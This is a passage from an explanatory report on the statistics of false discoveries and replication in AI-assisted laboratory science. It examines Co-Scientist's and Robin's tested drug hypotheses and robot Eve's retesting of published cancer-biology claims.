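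Replication can greatly raise the probability that a finding is true if teams report every attempt, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and 80 percent power, at least three positive results in ten studies raise that probability to 90 percent. Their calculation assumes no bias and fully independent studies, so it corresponds to the most favourable column of the table above.

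Other researchers have estimated the share of false findings from published p-values. If a claim is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the p-values of true claims cluster near zero. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (Jager and Leek, 2013) used this difference to separate the two groups among 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals. It estimated that 14 percent of the positive findings were false. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) instead estimated an upper limit, which was 13 percent for clinical trials, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 21 percent.

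These estimates depend on how results get published. Cao, Yi and Habiger (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values*, note that Jager and Leek's figure rises from 14 to 20 percent if the data include p-values of exactly 0.05. For psychology, an estimate from published results alone was 17.7 percent, while one that also used replication results was about 49 percent. The two estimates covered different sets of studies, however.

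The medical estimates contradict Ioannidis less than the titles suggest. His model implies that about 15 percent of positive results from large, well-run trials are false, which is close to the estimate from p-values in leading journals. P-values also can't reveal systematic error. A mislabelled bottle produces a real difference between wells and a small p-value, so these methods would count the result as a true finding. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that most published findings are false. But Ioannidis's warning about searches with low priors still applies, and a robot that screens thousands of AI proposals is much closer to the search for schizophrenia genes than to a large clinical trial.

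### When AI proposes many more hypotheses

At a fixed threshold, the number of false positives grows with the number of false claims tested. If an AI proposes 100,000 additives instead of 1,000 and 5 percent still work, the laboratory gets 4,750 false positives instead of 47.5, but 54 percent of the positives are false in both cases. That share grows if the additional proposals are worse. Suppose the best 1,000 ideas have a prior of 5 percent and the next 9,000 a prior of 1 percent:

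| | Best 1,000 | Next 9,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| True positives | 40 | 72 | 112 |
| False positives | 47.5 | 445.5 | 493 |
| Share of positives that are false | 54% | 86% | 81% |

The larger search finds almost three times as many useful additives, but they are harder to pick out. Repeating the 605 positives adds only 6 percent to the number of tests. If all errors are due to chance, 78 percent of the claims that pass again will be true. With a 2 percent shared error, only 29 percent will be true. The average prior odds are now about 1 to 70, or 1.4 percent. Because this is less than the shared error, Ioannidis's ceiling means that no amount of repetition in that laboratory could bring the probability to 50 percent. As AI makes hypotheses easier to propose, systematic errors that once seemed too rare to matter can account for most of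 the apparent discoveries. An AI that proposes better hypotheses has the opposite effect. With a prior of 20 percent and only chance errors, a single positive result would raise the probability to 80 percent.

A laboratory can also tighten the threshold. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The laboratory sorts the p-values of its m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

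k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × target rate

It then reports the k claims with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 tests, a target of 5 percent and 20 claims that pass, the threshold is 0.001. At most one false claim should fall below that threshold by chance, which is 5 percent of the 20 reported.

This procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a self-driving laboratory has to decide what to do after each result. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built software around a method called LORD, which adjusts the significance threshold as results arrive. Each test uses up part of a limited allowance for error, and each discovery restores some of it, so the threshold tightens during a long run of tests without a discovery. In one illustration, a p-value of 0.048 would pass the usual threshold, but LORD's threshold at that point was 0.0025.

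Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10 percent were true. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41 percent of the reported findings were false. LORD reduced that to 1.1 percent but also reduced power from 64 to 29 percent, so it avoided about 90 false findings and lost about 70 true ones. That is a good trade if each finding leads to an expensive trial. If a false finding only means running one more plate, a loose threshold followed by an independent retest would be better.

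No such procedure can correct p-values that are wrong to begin with. In Sargsyan's example, software compared five ideas for improving a model that classifies wines. A common but invalid test, which treated overlapping data as independent, gave three of them p-values near 0.00001. A valid test on separate data gave the same ideas p-values between 0.13 and 1.

### Why selected effects shrink

Even when a claim is true, the measured effect can be much too large. In the GPT-5 and Ginkgo run, with four wells per recipe, the difference between two recipes had a standard error of about 12 percent. Suppose an additive raises yield by 10 percent. To pass a 5 percent significance threshold, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 × 12, or about 24 percent, which is more than twice the true gain. Only about 13 percent of tests of this additive would pass, and those would show an average gain of about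 30 percent, three times the true one.

With 64 wells per recipe, the uncertainty falls to 3 percent. More than 90 percent of the tests would then detect the effect, and the average passing result would be about 10.5 percent. So exaggeration is mainly a problem when small experiments are combined with selection. Schimmack and Bartoš also found clear evidence that selective publication inflates effect sizes in published clinical trials, even though they estimated that the share of false positives was fairly low.

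Closed loops constantly select for promising results because the software keeps returning to whatever has looked good. Deciding when to stop a test based on its results adds to the problem. If a laboratory tests a useless additive in five equal batches, checks the accumulated data after each batch and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, its false-positive rate is about 14 percent instead of 5 percent. King recommends recording every such adaptation and using statistical methods that account for it.

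For an important claim, a separate confirmation run is simpler. People or software fix the recipe, the comparison, the number of wells and the decision rule, then collect new data from randomly assigned wells and analyze only that data. The lucky readings that helped the recipe win the search can't affect the new wells, so the new average is a fair estimate of the gain under those conditions. The true gain is probably smaller than the search estimate, so the confirmation run needs enough wells to detect a smaller effect. A run planned to detect the inflated 30 percent gain would probably miss a real gain of 10 percent.

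### What a negative result means

The same formula applies to negative results:

odds after = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

With a power of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, a negative result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.21. It would lower the probability of the earlier spermidine claim from 50 percent to 17 percent. For an additive with a 5 percent prior, the probability would fall to about 1 percent.

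This assumes that the experiment worked. If 30 percent of runs fail without anyone noticing, for instance because a nozzle is blocked, and a failed run always looks negative, a true claim gives a negative result 44 percent of the time and a false one 96.5 percent of the time. A negative result then lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 50 percent to 31 percent. In a laboratory where most runs failed this way, a negative result would be very weak evidence against the claim.

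Positive controls help reveal such failures. If the control gives no signal, the laboratory should discard the run and leave its confidence in the claim unchanged. Suppose the control catches nine out of ten failures and always gives a signal in a good run. When it passes, the chance of a hidden failure drops from 30 percent to about 4 percent. A negative result then lowers confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 20 percent, almost as far as it would if runs never failed.

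The control has to resemble the effect being tested. A well of ready-made green protein shows that the plate reader works, but it would glow even if the cell extract were inactive. A mixture that normally produces protein also tests the extract, but doesn't show whether the assay can detect a 10 percent gain. To test for that, the laboratory needs an additive already known to raise yield by about 10 percent. None of these controls would reveal a blocked spermidine nozzle. King notes that a balance reading, an image or flow sensor data is better evidence that a robot dispensed a liquid than a log of its commands.

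Even a run that worked may be too imprecise to rule out much. If the measured gain from spermidine is 2 percent with a standard error of 12 percentage points, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 22 percent to a gain of about 26 percent. The result is strong evidence against a claim that spermidine doubles the yield, but hardly any against a claim that it adds 10 percent. If the software records "no effect" for both claims, a later search may skip an additive that works.

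## AI hypotheses that have been tested in the laboratory

A success rate for an AI's hypotheses means little unless readers know how many ideas the AI produced, who chose which ones to test, and how demanding the test was. Three successes in five tests could reflect a good AI, good choices by the people who picked the five, or a test that most candidates would pass. In May 2026, Nature published descriptions of two systems that are detailed enough to start separating these explanations. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and research plans. Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results. People ran the experiments in both projects.

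### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them with the help of web searches, and a third sets them against each other in debates and picks the winners. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind of score chess players have, which rises with wins and falls with losses. In the standard formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

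P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 200 points means a 76 percent chance of winning. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. But the ratings only record which ideas the model prefers, and Gottweis and colleagues note that they are not based on independent ground truth.

The team also tested the reviewing agent on science questions with known answers. A randomly chosen correct idea would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models would probably do better, but reviews this unreliable can't replace an experiment.

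Human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary AI models on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank and 4 as the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

### Leukaemia drugs in cell cultures

The largest set of laboratory tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The aim was to find new uses for existing drugs. Co-Scientist searched about 78,000 possible pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. The team showed the 30 top-ranked leukaemia candidates to oncologists, who chose five, partly because earlier laboratory work had linked them to the disease. The experts took about three hours to make the selection.

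The laboratory exposed cultured leukaemia cells to increasing doses of each drug and measured how much their growth fell. The result is usually reported as the IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited a leukaemia cell line called MOLM-13. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect on it. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins, so being a statin was not enough for a drug to inhibit these cells.

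Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, looked best. Its IC50 was as low as 2 nanomoles per litre in some leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6, the non-leukaemia blood cell line used as a control. But in an earlier phase 2 trial, binimetinib had shown limited efficacy in people with acute myeloid leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying the drug in newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group that overlaps with the one in the earlier trial.

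The team then asked for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose what to test, this time three candidates. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13. The third, KIRA6, blocks a stress-response enzyme called IRE1α, and its effect varied greatly between cell lines. The table compares each line with the control:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomoles per litre) | Control IC50 divided by this IC50 |
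|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.3 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 0.2 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 0.1 |

Clinical Laboratory International reported that KIRA6 was selective for leukaemia cells and killed them at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harm healthy cells, but the factor of 18 applies only to KG-1a, one of the four leukaemia lines tested. NOMO-1 was barely more sensitive than the control cells. The other two lines were much less sensitive than the control, so a dose that halved their growth would harm the control cells more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. Testing that idea would require more stem-like lines, patient cells and healthy bone marrow.

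The published dose curves for the failed drugs cover only MOLM-13, the cell line on which KIRA6 was weakest. KIRA6 might also have looked like a failure if the team had judged it on that line alone, so the failed drugs might have done better in other lines.

### Drug combinations

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of drugs, and the team tested seven. Two drugs are synergistic if they achieve more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the team used the combination index:

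CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses in the mixture, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each drug that would achieve the same effect alone. If 10 units of the first drug or 20 units of the second would achieve the effect alone, but 3 and 6 units achieve it together, the index is 3/10 + 6/20, or 0.6. Any value below 1 counts as synergy.

Gottweis and colleagues reported that five of the seven combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a. Only two were synergistic in both cell lines, and both included selinexor, a drug that on its own strongly inhibited both lines.

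Some of the synergy results are less certain than others. Venetoclax and pinometostat counted as synergistic in KG-1a cells, but pinometostat alone never halved growth at any dose the team tried. For strong effects, D₂, the dose of pinometostat alone that would match the combination's effect, would therefore have to be extrapolated. The published charts for three-drug combinations show the largest positive interaction at any dose of the third drug, which makes synergy look stronger than it is.

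### Liver scarring and a hidden answer

For liver fibrosis, or scarring, Co-Scientist proposed targeting proteins that change gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Experts chose three of its top-ranked targets, and the team tested drugs against them in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which is already approved to treat cancer. Organoids are closer to a real liver than a culture of one cell type, but they can't show what a drug does to the rest of the body.

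In the last test, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. The DNA is packed into a protein shell that can attach to tails from different viruses, and the tail helps determine which bacteria the particle can enter. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

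This is stronger evidence about the AI's own judgment than the drug tests, because the AI put forward the answer in its own ranking. King's team had scored Adam's predecessor in a similar way. But in this test, people who knew the answer chose the question and supplied the background, so their description could have pointed towards it. The test also covered only one question, and a fair success rate would need many, chosen before anyone saw the system's answers.

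### Robin and the eye cells

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the eye's light-sensing cells, engulfs and digests their worn-out pieces. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well with age and is especially impaired in people with the disease.

To find a treatment idea, the AI system Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used 151 papers to propose ten disease mechanisms and a way to test each one. An AI judge ranked boosting phagocytosis first. Robin then used about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drug candidates, which the judge also ranked. The researchers tested the top five, so the AI influenced the selection more than in the Co-Scientist drug tests. Experts still influenced the ranking, because the team had based the judge's instructions on comparisons the experts made.

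The researchers treated a standard line of human retinal cells with each candidate drug for an hour, then added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Control cells received the solvent without a drug. After three hours, an instrument measured each cell's glow. Robin had suggested pieces of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. The beads are a proxy, since a drug that makes cells swallow more beads may not help them digest the material that builds up in an eye.

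Y-27632, which inhibits the enzyme Rho kinase, increased the uptake of beads. In a second round, Robin's candidates included ripasudil, a Rho kinase inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil appeared to work better, but estimates of its effect differ widely. Robin's analysis showed 7.5 times as much uptake as in the control cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment showed 1.75 times as much. The published paper gives a figure of 1.89, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

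The described difference in methods doesn't explain this gap. The human analyst subtracted a background signal b from the treated reading T and the control reading C, which gives

fold increase = (T − b) / (C − b)

If the drug raises the reading, subtracting the same background from the treated and untreated readings makes their ratio larger. This should have made the human estimate slightly higher than Robin's, but it was four times lower. The difference more likely comes from the choice of which cells to include, which Ghareeb and colleagues say can vary between analysts. Both analyses found an increase, but a fourfold disagreement about its size matters when comparing drugs.

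The comparison with Y-27632 was also uneven, because the team used ripasudil at 100 micromoles per litre and Y-27632 at 20. They had generally chosen the highest concentration they found in the literature. Ripasudil may be the better drug, or the cells may have responded to the higher dose. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

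Robin next suggested measuring gene activity, and the team found that a gene called ABCA1, which helps cells export fats, was about three times as active after treatment. The abstract of the published paper, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), describes this experiment as a way to explain how ripasudil works, but in the earlier version the treated cells had received Y-27632. The two drugs inhibit the same enzyme, so the result may also hold for ripasudil, but that would need its own test. The experiment also doesn't show that ABCA1 caused the extra phagocytosis. Blocking the gene and checking whether the drug still increased phagocytosis would test that more directly.

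In a 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say that the published study adds tests in retinal stem cells taken from people. The study also reports that KL001, an experimental compound that affects cells' daily rhythm, increased phagocytosis. Tests in a second type of cell make it less likely that the effect is limited to one cell line, but they don't show whether either drug slows the loss of sight.

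### Were the ideas already in the literature?

Much of the evidence behind Robin's idea was already available. Its literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in poorly performing retinal cells from human donors. Other researchers had proposed Rho kinase inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye. Ghareeb and colleagues make the narrower claim that Robin was the first to propose these inhibitors for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Once someone had connected those findings, ripasudil was a natural choice because it also inhibits Rho kinase and doctors already use it in the eye.

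Some people on social media said the idea was obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, answers in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that "everyone can debate how obvious it was", but that the discovery could still help patients. The developers agree that it was not a leap like "move 37", a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. FutureHouse makes a stronger claim for KL001, saying that to its knowledge nobody had proposed that mechanism before.

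Co-Scientist's results also vary in novelty. Binimetinib had already reached a leukaemia trial. Researchers had studied KIRA6's target, IRE1α, in the same leukaemia, though Co-Scientist found no earlier test of KIRA6 itself and rated the idea as moderately novel. The Imperial researchers had not published their explanation, so the system could not have copied it from their paper, but it could have inferred the explanation from earlier findings. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a commentary on both systems for Nature, thinks the systems' confirmed hypotheses largely recombine known facts, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

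Checking novelty is difficult for an AI. When Google's team gave Co-Scientist's reviewing agent ideas that had already been published, it rated them 6.1 out of 10 for novelty without web search and 2.4 with it. Even with search, the system can miss earlier work behind paywalls because it relies on open-access papers.

Whether a useful treatment came from a new idea or a neglected paper makes no difference to a patient, but it matters when people use the result to judge the AI. If earlier papers already showed that Rho kinase inhibitors increase phagocytosis, ripasudil was likely to work, and a positive test is weaker evidence that the AI can make surprising predictions. It may still show that the AI is good at finding promising connections that people have overlooked.

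### What the counts leave out

The table gives the published counts. In the drug tests, "held up" means only that the candidate had the predicted effect on cells or organoids:

| Test | Ideas generated | Who chose what to test | Tested | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 shown to experts; full total missing | Oncologists | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, drugs new to leukaemia | Missing | Experts | 3 | 1, in some cell lines |
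| Co-Scientist, drug combinations | Missing | Not specified | 7 | 5 in one cell line, 3 in the other, 2 in both |
| Co-Scientist, liver targets | Missing | Experts | 3 | 2 |
| Co-Scientist, spread of bacterial DNA | Missing | The system's ranking | 1 compared with an unpublished result | 1 |
| Robin, first round | 30 | The AI judge's ranking | 5 or 10 | At least 1 |
| Robin, second round | Missing | Not specified | 10 | At least 2, if KL001 belongs to this round |

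The preprint reports that the team tested five candidates in Robin's first round, but FutureHouse's account gives ten. The preprint's methods list 21 compounds, two of which the team used together. That makes 20 treatments, which would fit ten candidates in each round. This discrepancy makes Robin's success rate hard to calculate, even for the candidates that reached the laboratory.

The untested ideas add much more uncertainty. Of the 30 leukaemia drugs that the oncologists saw, three worked in the experiment, two failed and 25 were not tested, so the share of the list that would have worked could be anywhere from 10 to 93 percent. Even if the five tested drugs had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The total is clearer for the 2026 Chalmers system, which had nine of its 1,933 yeast hypotheses checked.

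Experts probably raised the success rate by choosing well, though the data can't show by how much. If only six of the 30 drugs would have passed, five picked at random would include three or more successes only about 4 percent of the time, but oncologists who recognised the best candidates could easily do that well. A list with more effective drugs and less skilled selection could produce the same result.

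A laboratory could separate the two by testing three groups of drugs without telling its staff which was which: a random sample from the AI's list, the experts' favourites from that list, and drugs that experts chose without AI. Testing a few randomly chosen approved drugs as well would show how easy the test is to pass. If a third of these inhibited leukaemia cells at the doses used, three successes out of five would be much less impressive. Neither project's published counts include such a comparison.

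No outside group appears to have repeated the main drug results from either project, although Gottweis and colleagues ran three biological replicates of each cell test, which supports repeatability. Google has published Co-Scientist's prompts and an outline of its logic, but not its full source code. Other laboratories could still test KIRA6 or ripasudil, since they would need only the compound, the cells and the protocol. Robin's published paper has two authors at Fordham University, as well as Silvia Finnemann, who co-wrote earlier work on Rho kinase and phagocytosis that the preprint cites. Their involvement adds expertise, but a test by co-authors is not an independent replication.

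### From cells to patients

These results support the claim that AI can propose biological hypotheses worth testing, but they are much weaker support for the claim that AI can do a scientist's work alone. Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams describe their systems as collaborators and say that a scientist would always be in the loop. The experiments fit that description, since people chose most of the leukaemia candidates, replaced Robin's suggested test material with beads and did all the laboratory work. People also played a large part in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo run.

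The drug results are even weaker as evidence about patients. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 percent of candidate drugs would help people with a disease, and that 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the others would pass a cell test. A positive result would then triple the odds that a drug helps patients, raising the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. That is useful for deciding what to study next, but far from enough to prescribe the drug. Binimetinib, for example, was potent in cell culture but had limited efficacy in its earlier trial.

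As of April 2026, according to Axios, no fully AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. This is partly because trials take years and the newest systems have only just begun to propose candidates. The lack of successes is therefore weak evidence that the drugs don't work, but it also means nobody can yet estimate how often a promising cell result from such a system leads to a treatment.

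Scripps AI Enablement's survey, *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, lists 65 systems and puts 22 of them in its highest category of evidence, "wet-lab" validation. The label is broad enough to include Dr.Sai, which analyses particle collider data. The survey counts systems instead of hypotheses, so a system that succeeded once in a hundred attempts could get the same label as one that succeeded every time. Zitnik and colleagues describe the whole loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

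Other AI-generated leads, from PerturbAI's October 2026 work with Scripps Research, have not yet been tested in the laboratory, so they don't yet count as successes or failures. PerturbAI, whose co-founder Xin Jin is also a professor at Scripps, combines AI with what OpenAI calls one of the largest datasets ever assembled from living brains. Publishing the full list of leads, the rule for choosing among them and the criteria for success before the first experiment would let readers see how many leads any later success rate is based on.

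## Repeating laboratory experiments by robot and in other laboratories

Most results in biology are never retested by another group, and no other group has yet retested the drug candidates from Co-Scientist and Robin. Robots could make retesting more common by making it cheaper. King's group tried this with its robot Eve, which retested claims from published papers on breast cancer.

### How Eve tested 74 claims

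*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) started with 12,260 papers. Text-mining software extracted 35,925 statements that seemed to report a drug changing a gene's expression (how actively cells use the gene). The team kept only statements that linked genes in two computer models of breast cancer to cancer drugs or dietary supplements that were easy to buy, which left 74 statements, such as "curcumin lowers the expression of CTNNB1".

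Two teams tested the statements with Eve, months apart but in the same laboratory. They used two lines of breast cancer cells, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. Robots exposed the cells to each compound at 10 micromoles per litre for 24 hours, then broke them open and measured the gene's expression by PCR. PCR roughly doubles the copies of a chosen genetic sequence in each cycle, so a more active gene reaches a detectable level sooner. If C is the number of cycles a gene needs, then

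expression with drug / expression without = 2^−[(C gene − C control gene) with drug − (C gene − C control gene) without drug]

The control gene is one that the drug should not affect, and it corrects for wells that contain more cells. If the drug delays detection of the gene by one cycle relative to the control gene, expression has halved. Eve did not run a closed loop, because the hypotheses came from the papers and did not need revising. People still did some of the work, including adding the gene-specific reagents by hand.

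The teams then counted how many repeat measurements rose and how many fell. If a drug has no effect, rises and falls are equally likely, so ten rises out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

Roper and colleagues sort the results with terms borrowed from metrology:

| Term in the study | What Eve had to find | Statements | Usual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change for one team in one cell line, in either direction | 43 | Repeatability |
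| Reproducible | The change the paper reported, in the same cell line | 6 | Replication |
| Robust (minor) | The reported change in MDA-MB-231, when the paper had used MCF7 | 4 | Replication in different cells |
| Robust (major) | The reported change in either line, when the paper had used neither | 12 | Replication in different cells |

The last three rows add up to the study's headline figure of 22. Nobody reran the papers' original analyses, so the study includes no reproduction in the sense of rechecking old data. A consistent change in the opposite direction also counts as "repeatable", so a repeatable result doesn't necessarily mean the paper was right.

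### What the 22 successes mean

The University of Cambridge announced that fewer than a third of 74 papers were reproducible. But Eve tested single statements from 64 papers, and most papers make many claims. The total of 22 also includes only 21 distinct statements, because it counts the finding that the drug SAHA lowered expression of the gene CCND1 once for each of the two cell lines. For two of the 21, the original paper had called the effect statistically insignificant, so Eve's evidence was stronger than the paper's.

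The summary also treats every other statement as a failure. For 31 of the 74, Eve found no significant change, which is inconclusive. Of the 43 with a significant change, 21 matched the paper and 13 went the opposite way. The other nine don't allow a clear comparison, in several cases because the software had misread the paper. Eve's results therefore agreed with the paper in 62 percent of the 34 clear comparisons. Coin tosses would match the paper at least that often about one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence that the papers predict what happens in Eve's cells.

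Some of the 43 changes are probably due to chance. With two teams and two cell lines, a statement could be tested up to four times. If none of the drugs had any effect and each test had a false-positive rate of 5 percent, about 14 of the 74 statements would still pass at least once.

The published p-values also look too small. For caffeic acid and the gene p53, the study reports 0.0439, which is the probability of exactly eight rises in ten measurements. A standard sign test would add the probabilities of nine and ten rises and, if a fall would also have counted, of eight or more falls. This two-sided test gives 0.109, which is above the 5 percent threshold. The other p-values fit the same pattern. Recalculating them all with the two-sided test puts seven of the 43 statements above the threshold, including five of the 21 matches. The papers had predicted a direction for those 21, so a one-sided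 test is defensible for them, and only caffeic acid fails it.

### Why another cell line may give another answer

People who read the original papers found that more than half of the 43 statements came from experiments that used neither of Eve's two cell lines. The choice of cells matters because a drug can only act on what a cell contains. Fulvestrant, a breast cancer drug, makes cells break down their oestrogen receptors. Eve found that it raised expression of the gene ERBB3 in MCF7 cells, as the original paper had reported, but not in MDA-MB-231 cells, which have no oestrogen receptors. A laboratory that used only MDA-MB-231 cells would have recorded a failed replication, although Eve reproduced the reported result in MCF7 cells.

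A mismatch can have other harmless explanations. Cell lines change genetically over time, so one laboratory's MCF7 cells may differ from another's. Eve used a single dose, while the paper on resveratrol and the gene TXNIP had reported a rise at some concentrations and a fall at others. A paper may also have reported the level of a protein, which does not always follow the expression of its gene.

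A contradiction in the same cell line is harder to explain. One paper reported that resveratrol raises the tumour-suppressing gene PTEN in MCF7 cells, but Eve measured a fall in both cell lines. Roper and colleagues say this raises questions about the original result but does not invalidate it. How much a failure in different cells counts against a claim depends on the claim's wording. Such a failure is hardly evidence against "fulvestrant raises ERBB3 in MCF7 cells", but it is good evidence against "fulvestrant raises ERBB3 in breast cancer".

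### Replication projects run by people

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, repeated whole experiments, including many on mice. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

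None of the 193 experiments came with a complete protocol. One paper, for instance, left out how many cells to inject into each mouse and exactly when to measure the tumours. The original authors were extremely helpful for 26 percent of the experiments, and unhelpful or silent for 32 percent. The team could not obtain the original data in any form for 68 percent. One laboratory agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the two institutions had not completed the paperwork after more than a year, so the replication team made its own.

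Expert reviewers approved detailed plans for 87 experiments before any work began, but two-thirds of the 76 experiments that the team started still needed changes. In one, at least 80 percent of the cancer cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could begin. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 percent, so the claim about tumours was left untested rather than refuted. On average, a study took 197 weeks from the choice of paper to publication, including 90 weeks for the experiments.

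Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments with the originals. The success rate depends on the criterion. For original effects that were positive and reported as numbers:

| Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The new effect is in the same direction | 79% |
| Original and new data together give a significant effect | 62% |
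| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| The original effect lies within the new 95% confidence interval | 18% |

The first criterion is easy to meet, since chance alone would produce a pass half the time. About 87 percent should have passed the third if the original effects were accurate. The median effect in the replications was 85 percent smaller than in the original papers. Many of the effects may therefore be real but much weaker than reported, which is what selection for striking results would produce. Original findings of no effect replicated better. Counting both positive and null effects, 46 percent passed at least three of five criteria.

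The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative sampled research from across Brazil instead of selecting influential papers. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* describes a plan to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in at least three laboratories each. Repeating an experiment in several laboratories can show whether a claim fails everywhere or only at one site. According to eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, the team chose experiments that used one of three common methods: a dye test of how many cells are alive, a form of PCR, and a raised maze that measures anxiety in rodents. In the first published results, 15 to 45 percent of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the team used. The team has since revised the range to 20 to 44 percent.

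The two projects and Eve all found that many published effects were weaker or did not reappear in independent tests. Their results cannot be used to rank fields or countries by reliability, because they sampled different claims and judged them by different rules.

### What the projects cost

The cancer project cost $1,524,640 in total, according to an appendix to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The paper's main text gives a cost of about $53,000 per experiment, but that figure is the total divided by the 29 studies the team began. Dividing the total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,500 per experiment.

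Roper and colleagues estimate that Eve's approach could test all 35,925 statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. They compare this with the cancer project's $52,574 per paper, a ratio of almost 190. Cost per effect is a fairer comparison. The cancer project compared 158 effects at about $9,650 each, which lowers the ratio to about 35. This still overstates the robot's advantage, because Eve measured one gene at one dose in cultured cells, while the cancer project often had to grow tumours in mice. The $278 is also a projection. The first 74 statements took about 18 months, so Eve's successor would have to work roughly 145 times faster to meet the five-year estimate.

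The Brazilian initiative had a grant of one million reais, about $275,000. It planned 180 to 300 or more repeats, which left at most about $1,500 for each, so the grant probably paid more for materials than for people's time.

### What a robot improves and what it leaves alone

Robots would help most with missing details. If the original laboratory had run its experiment from code, the file would contain the volumes, waiting times and temperatures that Errington and colleagues had to request by email. Robots can also fill a 384-well plate in a complicated layout that people would probably get wrong. Once a protocol works, running it again costs little beyond reagents and machine time, so a laboratory can afford more repeats.

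Eve's results show that variation between operators can remain after partial automation. Team 2 found significant changes for 36 statements and team 1 for nine, with only two statements in common. In one, SAHA lowered CCND1, as the paper had reported. In the other, etoposide lowered p53, whereas the paper had reported a rise, though in a variant form of the gene. Team 2 probably found more changes partly because it had more repeat measurements and could detect smaller effects. But King told the University of Cambridge that the most important difference the researchers found was that "it matters who does the experiment".

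A robot can also repeat an error exactly. It will treat whatever is in a flask labelled MCF7 as MCF7 cells. The cancer project therefore published DNA fingerprints of its cell lines and tests for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant. A robot also cannot detect that a drug stock is mislabelled or degraded.

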